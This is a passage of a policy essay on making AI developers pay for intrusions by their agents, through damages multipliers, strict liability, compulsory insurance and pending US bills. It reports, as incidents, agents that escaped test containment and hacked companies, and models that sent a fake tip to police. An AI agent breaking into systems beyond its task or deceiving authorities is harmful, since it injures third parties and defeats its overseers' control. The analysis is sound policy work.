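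A developer with plenty of cash can also ignore an insurer's demands and cover its own losses. For the same reason, Weil and colleagues expect carmakers to rely less on insurance than ordinary drivers do. Insurers also may not yet know what to demand. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, believed their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys may have covered different companies, but the gap is large enough to suggest many underwriters are too optimistic.

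In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff argue from the experience of cybersecurity that the combination of liability and insurance is unlikely to make AI safe by itself. Trout and colleagues are more hopeful, provided that insurers test agents and help to write standards before the losses arrive, as they did with electricity. The comparison with electricity is limited because a fire insurer could expect to pay for most of the damage if a building burned down, while an AI developer's insurer would pay for only a small part of a catastrophe.

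Insurers would probably have the most influence over small deployers and outside testers, which can't cover a large loss themselves and may need insurance to win contracts. Six of the eight known cases trace back to tests built by one outside company, so better containment at firms like that could prevent many intrusions. But these companies are the most likely to be judgment-proof, and Shavell showed that such companies have too little reason to buy insurance. A tester with $10 million in assets that buys $25 million of cover pays part of the premium to cover harm to others that it could not have compensated from its own assets. It is unlikely to buy that much cover unless the developers that hire it insist.

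## Ways to correct a price that is too low

By the estimates for the example firm, a developer expects to pay for only 12% to 15% of the harm its agents cause, so it would skip some containment that would prevent more harm than it costs. Lawmakers could raise the share the developer pays, make sure someone can pay after a disaster, or set rules for developers instead of relying on a price.

### Multiplying damages

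Suppose one agent intrusion in five leads to a payment, because the other victims never notice, don't sue or lose in court. A developer that pays the full loss in that one case has paid for only a fifth of the harm. Polinsky and Shavell proposed a remedy in *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* (1998), which is to divide the loss by the chance that the defendant has to pay for it:

$1.76 million ÷ 0.2 = $8.8 million

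The developer then pays $8.8 million for one intrusion in five, or an average of $1.76 million per intrusion. Each award consists of $1.76 million in compensation and $7.04 million in punitive damages. This four-to-one ratio of punitive damages to compensation is well below the nine to one that the judge allowed in WhatsApp's case against NSO. If only 15% of intrusions led to payment, the award would be about $11.7 million and the ratio 5.7 to one, which a court might still allow.

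At least one court has reasoned this way. In *Mathias v. Accor* (2003), the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld $186,000 in punitive damages for each of two motel guests bitten by bedbugs, 37 times each guest's compensation. It did so partly because the motel would often escape liability for such small claims. But the motel's managers knew about the bedbugs, and in most states a developer that was merely careless wouldn't owe punitive damages. A multiplier for agent intrusions would therefore need a new statute.

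The chance of payment is also hard to estimate, and it changes with the award. More victims will sue for $8.8 million than for $1.76 million. If half of all intrusions then lead to payment, the right award falls to about $3.5 million. A victim that expects five times its loss has less reason to protect its passwords. The court could send the extra money to a public fund, though victims would then have less reason to sue. A sensible compromise would let victims keep enough of the extra money to cover their legal costs.

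### Damages for near misses

A multiplier doesn't help with a disaster so large that the developer can't pay for it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes collecting some of the damages earlier, when an AI system does modest harm in a way that could have ended in catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts in such cases should add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the developer risked and couldn't have paid for, without requiring the victim to prove malice.

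Suppose a developer could pay at most $100 billion, and its agents have a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The part it couldn't pay is $400 billion, which gives an expected loss of $40 million a year. If nine ordinary intrusions a year lead to awards, each should carry an extra:

0.0001 × $400 billion ÷ 9 ≈ $4.4 million

To estimate the chance of a disaster, a court could use the developer's internal risk assessments, testimony from forecasters and replays of the run, like those Anthropic made of the agent that stopped by itself. Replays can show how often the agent would have gone further, but not how often that would have caused $500 billion of damage. Two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of ten, which would make the award $4.4 million or $44 million. A defender of the proposal can reply that courts now charge nothing for this risk, which in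 effect estimates it at zero and is surely too low, so even the lowest credible figure would be an improvement.

Constitutional limits on punitive damages would allow some of these awards. The extra $4.4 million is 2.5 times the example firm's loss, but $44 million is 25 times. The Supreme Court lets judges consider harm that could have happened. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme might have cost the victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it said this must be potential harm to the plaintiff, and an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt other people. The $44 million award would therefore probably fail. A legislature could instead have the state collect the money as a civil penalty, which faces different constitutional limits.

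Near-miss damages also work only if the company can pay them. An outside tester with $10 million in assets couldn't pay nine awards of $4.4 million a year, so the proposal suits large developers better.

### Strict liability

Weil warned that an agent could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its agents cause however careful it was, so the victim doesn't have to prove intent or carelessness. That proof depends on records inside the developer's company. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that requiring it is an impossible burden.

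Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and a court could extend it to testing an AI model's hacking skills. But the common-law rule mainly protects people and physical property, so a statute would have to name response costs and lost profit to cover them. Courts also make employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, and Weil and colleagues think courts could plausibly extend that rule to AI agents.

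Suppose strict liability doubled the example firm's chance of winning to 80%, and three quarters of victims sued instead of half. With a quarter of intrusions still unnoticed, the developer would pay for 45% of the harm. In the earlier containment budget, the developer would have to pay for at least 72% under strict liability before it bought stronger isolation for its tests, so damages would also need to be multiplied by about 1.6. Under a negligence rule, 39% was enough, but under strict liability courts don't have to decide what careful containment looks like, and developers pay for the risk that remains in every extra test.

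#### The competing bills

Two proposals in Congress differ on this point. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would amend the federal anti-hacking law. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and hadn't put reasonable safeguards in place, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. A company that was testing its model's hacking skills could hardly deny knowing about them, so most disputes would be about the safeguards. The bill would remove the biggest obstacle for the 2026 victims, which is the need to show that a person meant to break in.

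Stanciuc reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further and hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue, and the victim of an agent intrusion is usually a third party.

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. According to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill covers dangerous defects present when a system is deployed. It fits the known cases less well because most of the agents that broke in were still being tested.

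The Future of Life Institute also offers state legislatures a model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). It covers development and training and overrides contracts that limit liability, but it applies only to catastrophes, such as 100 deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months. A developer's agents could break into 568 companies like the example firm in a year without reaching $1 billion, even if all the losses counted as property damage. The bill also exempts independent suppliers of evaluation tools, which would probably include Irregular. The developer would then owe the damages, and it is better able to pay them.

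### Compulsory insurance

The tester with $10 million in assets had no reason to spend $100,000 a year on a precaution that cut the chance of a $5 billion disaster from 1% to 0.1%, because bankruptcy capped its loss. If the law required it to carry $100 million of liability cover, the premium for this risk alone, at a loss ratio of 65%, would be about $1.5 million a year without the precaution and $154,000 with it. The tester would then buy the precaution, because doing so would save it more than $1.2 million a year after the precaution's cost.

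Any minimum limit above roughly $11 million would justify the precaution, even if the insurer cut the premium only by the fall in expected claims. Insurers already advertise limits of $25 million to $50 million for AI risks, so a useful requirement could be introduced before the market is able to cover a catastrophe. Weil and colleagues favour compulsory cover for certain AI uses and compare it with car insurance, which guarantees accident victims a minimum level of protection.

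The calculation assumes that the insurer can tell whether the tester has taken the precaution. Cyber insurers' record gives reason to doubt this, and a company that must buy insurance will look for the insurer that asks the fewest questions, so the law would have to set a minimum standard of inspection as well as a minimum coverage limit. A $1.5 million premium could also drive small testers out of business. That is the right result if a tester refuses a $100,000 precaution, but a bad one if insurers charge everyone the high price because they can't tell who has taken it.

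### Pools and state backing

Some losses are too large for any one insurer to cover. American nuclear plants have had a special liability scheme since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor. This provides about $16 billion in total, and operators owe nothing beyond that unless Congress decides otherwise.

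Trout and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI: a mutual insurer owned by the leading developers. If ten developers shared a $5 billion disaster equally, each would pay $500 million and the victims would be compensated. But each developer would bear only a tenth of the harm it caused. If a developer paid for containment that cut society's expected disaster losses by $45 million a year, it would save only $4.5 million a year itself.

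After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to monitor each other. Its inspectors rate every plant, and the industry's own property insurer considers those ratings when it sets premiums. AI developers would also have good reason to inspect each other, since each would owe money for the others' mistakes. But they compete fiercely and have secrets to protect, which was mostly not true of electricity companies in different states.

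Under the terrorism scheme, the government shares insurers' losses from large attacks. Trout and colleagues recall that construction froze and aircraft were grounded when insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They warn that an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew in the same way. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, as later amended, requires insurers to offer terrorism cover. After a large attack, each insurer pays losses up to 20% of its yearly premiums for the lines involved, and the government pays 80% of the rest, up to an overall limit of $100 billion.

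Take the insurer of 10,000 firms that faced a $4.5 billion shared event on premiums of $417 million:

| | Without state backing | With terrorism-style backing |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's cost in the shared event | $4.5 billion | about $970 million |
| Capital needed beyond that year's premiums | $4.1 billion | about $550 million |
| Cost of that capital per policy | $33,000 a year | about $4,400 a year |

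Taxpayers would take on the other $3.5 billion. If the loss has a 1% chance of happening each year, that is a subsidy of about $3,500 per policy. The government could charge a fee equal to the subsidy, and the insurer could afford it because its own expected claims would fall by the same amount. But cheaper insurance for victims wouldn't make developers more careful, so the government should also keep the right to recover what it pays from the developer. The existing terrorism scheme probably wouldn't pay for harm caused by an agent that was only trying to finish its task, since it covers acts meant to coerce a population or influence a government.

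Trout and colleagues also list catastrophe bonds as a private alternative. An insurer borrows from investors, who earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Investors would want to know the odds of that disaster, and nobody knows them for agent intrusions.

### Fixed penalties

For a small victim, proving a loss can cost more than the loss itself. A statute could instead set a fixed sum, say $100,000 for each organisation an agent enters, with no proof of damage required. If the 15 systems that ran the malicious package from Anthropic's agent belonged to 15 organisations, Anthropic would owe $1.5 million. Counting organisations also avoids the problem in California's lawsuit, where the total ranges from $2,500 to $44 million depending on what counts as one violation.

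Under a flat sum, the developer owes the same $100,000 whether its agent reads one file or wipes a database, so once the agent is inside, the penalty gives the developer no reason to stop it quickly. The flat sum therefore works better as a minimum, with additional ordinary damages for any victim that can prove a greater loss.

### Reports and logs

Prompt notice and full logs can save a victim a lot of money, but a developer may lose by providing them. Suppose early logs would halve the example firm's spending on staff time, forensics and rebuilding, which would cut its loss by $700,000 to $1.06 million. The same logs would be evidence against the developer. If they raised the firm's chance of winning from 40% to 80%, and half of victims sue, the developer's expected payment would rise:

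- without the logs, 0.5 × 40% × $1.76 million ≈ $352,000
- with the logs, 0.5 × 80% × $1.06 million ≈ $424,000

Keeping quiet about an intrusion leaves the developer $72,000 better off and the victim $700,000 worse off. A duty to notify victims and hand over logs would correct this, particularly if the penalty for delay grew each day. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services Australia about an intrusion it had already documented. A penalty of $100,000 a day after the first three days would have cost OpenAI $2.6 million.

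Existing and proposed reporting duties mostly serve governments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, which leaves out most agent intrusions. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would require reports to the Department of Homeland Security and the preservation of forensic records, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors. The records are meant for investigators, but a small amendment could give victims a right to the parts that concern their own systems, probably at little cost.

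On 9 October, the Trump administration's new AI task force told companies to disclose incidents "immediately" and remedy "any and all harm", according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Its statement specified no consequences, and a press statement can't create a legal duty.

Developers may also be willing to share lessons from incidents if they aren't penalised for it. Trout and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure for severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database for the rest, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA can usually avoid a penalty for it. Anonymous reports would help insurers, which have hardly any data on near misses, but they wouldn't help victims recover their costs.

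### Would heavy liability discourage testing?

Most of the known intrusions happened in tests, and most are on record because a developer disclosed them. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that, in addition to the eight cases counted earlier, Google has since revealed that its Gemini model hacked three companies during tests in May. If every disclosure leads to a large bill, developers may run fewer tests and stop searching their old records. This is the most serious objection to raising the price, because tests can reveal a dangerous ability before a model reaches the public.

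A damages multiplier could lead a developer to cancel a worthwhile test if a court applies it when it isn't needed. Suppose a hacking test is worth $300,000 to the developer after its costs and has a 5% chance of causing a $1.76 million intrusion. The expected harm is $88,000, so the test is worth running. If the developer always reports its intrusions, none of the harm escapes liability and no multiplier is justified. If a court still multiplies the damages by five, the expected payment is $440,000 and the developer cancels the test. Other people lose too, because knowing what the model could do would have made them safer.

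One case already suggests that disclosure can backfire. Stanciuc writes that the task force's warning followed Anthropic's own report that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. A company that had found the same thing and not reported it would have attracted no warning.

The multiplier could instead reward disclosure. A developer that promptly told the victim and handed over its logs would pay the actual loss, $1.06 million in the example. One that hid the intrusion would pay five times the full loss, $8.8 million, if somebody found out. Disclosure would cost less on average if the chance of discovery were above 12%. The chance may well be lower for an intrusion that left little trace, so the law would also need a heavier penalty for deliberate concealment and protection for employees who report it. The *AI Liability Report* (2025) from ARI, a group that lobbies for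 AI safeguards, similarly pairs liability with legal immunity as a reward for audits and disclosure.

Damages for intrusions during tests could also depend on containment. A developer that ran its test in a sealed environment, with staff ready to stop it, might owe only compensation. A developer that saw its agents reach the internet and carried on, as OpenAI did in May, would also face the multiplier. This is less simple than pure strict liability because a court would have to judge the containment, but only to decide on the extra damages. The law should charge for intrusions by released models in the same way. A developer that skipped its tests would then save little, since it would pay for the intrusions after release that the tests would have caught.

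None of this can be checked against experience. Developers disclosed the 2026 cases when no victim had made them pay, and nobody knows how many they would have disclosed if each one had cost them $8.8 million.

### When a rule is better than a price

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that liability works better than safety rules when the company knows more than a regulator about the risk and how to reduce it, but worse when the company couldn't pay for the harm or would often escape a lawsuit. Developers know more about containment than any regulator, but they often escape lawsuits, and none could pay for the worst disasters. That suggests keeping liability for ordinary intrusions and adding rules to prevent catastrophes.

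In the containment budget, staff on call with authority to stop a test cost $2 million a year and prevented $20 million of harm, so they would cover their cost even if the estimate of harm were ten times too high. A legislature could start by requiring them, because that rule doesn't depend on an accurate price for the harm. Stronger isolation cost $18 million and prevented $25 million of harm, so it isn't worthwhile if the estimate is more than about 39% too high. Monitoring every action cost more than the harm it prevented. Justifying a rule that requires isolation or monitoring would take a more accurate estimate of harm than anyone has.

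The AI Kill Switch Act resembles the on-call measure. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). But OpenAI could have stopped its test in May and let it run, so the ability to stop a model helps only if somebody also has a duty to use it. The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to publish standards for securing agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). A negligence rule badly needs a definition of careful containment, and courts could use such standards to decide on one.

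A court can also impose a rule on one company through an injunction, as the nonprofit LASST and California are asking courts to do with OpenAI. Unlike damages, which let a developer carry on as long as it pays, an injunction makes it stop. An injunction is the better remedy when a developer keeps running tests that agents have already escaped and the next escape might reach a hospital. But the judge has to describe what the developer must do, and an order to prevent further intrusions gives engineers little guidance.

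Governments could go further and block a dangerous model. Anthropic's draft proposal would allow this only for a model that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A high threshold makes sense for such a drastic power, but it leaves ordinary intrusions to damages and insurance.

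### What has become law

None of the federal proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Main change | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Liability for developers without reasonable safeguards | Announced in the Senate, October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Liability despite reasonable care | House draft, October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Product liability for AI systems | Senate bill, September 2025 |
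| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to stop models, incident reports, preserved records | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal standards for securing agents | House bill, September 2026 |
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | Strict liability for catastrophes | Model text for states, July 2026 |

No bill in Congress seems to include a damages multiplier, near-miss damages or compulsory insurance for agent intrusions. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the Hawley–Murphy bill as already introduced, but Hawley's press release says only that the senators announced it.

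The White House opposes new rules but favors liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build, Stanciuc reports. But the administration means existing liability law, which is the source of the low price. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that at a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, while Republican senators including Joni Ernst and Rick Scott stressed the need to keep up with China. Competition with China is a better argument against broad limits on AI development than against making developers pay for break-ins. Nine intrusions like the example firm's would cost a developer about $16 million a year at full price, a small fraction of what the leading developers spend on computing.

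States could act first, unless Congress stops them. A bipartisan House draft from June would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That might block a state version of the Future of Life Institute's bill, which makes development a ground for liability. Federal bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.
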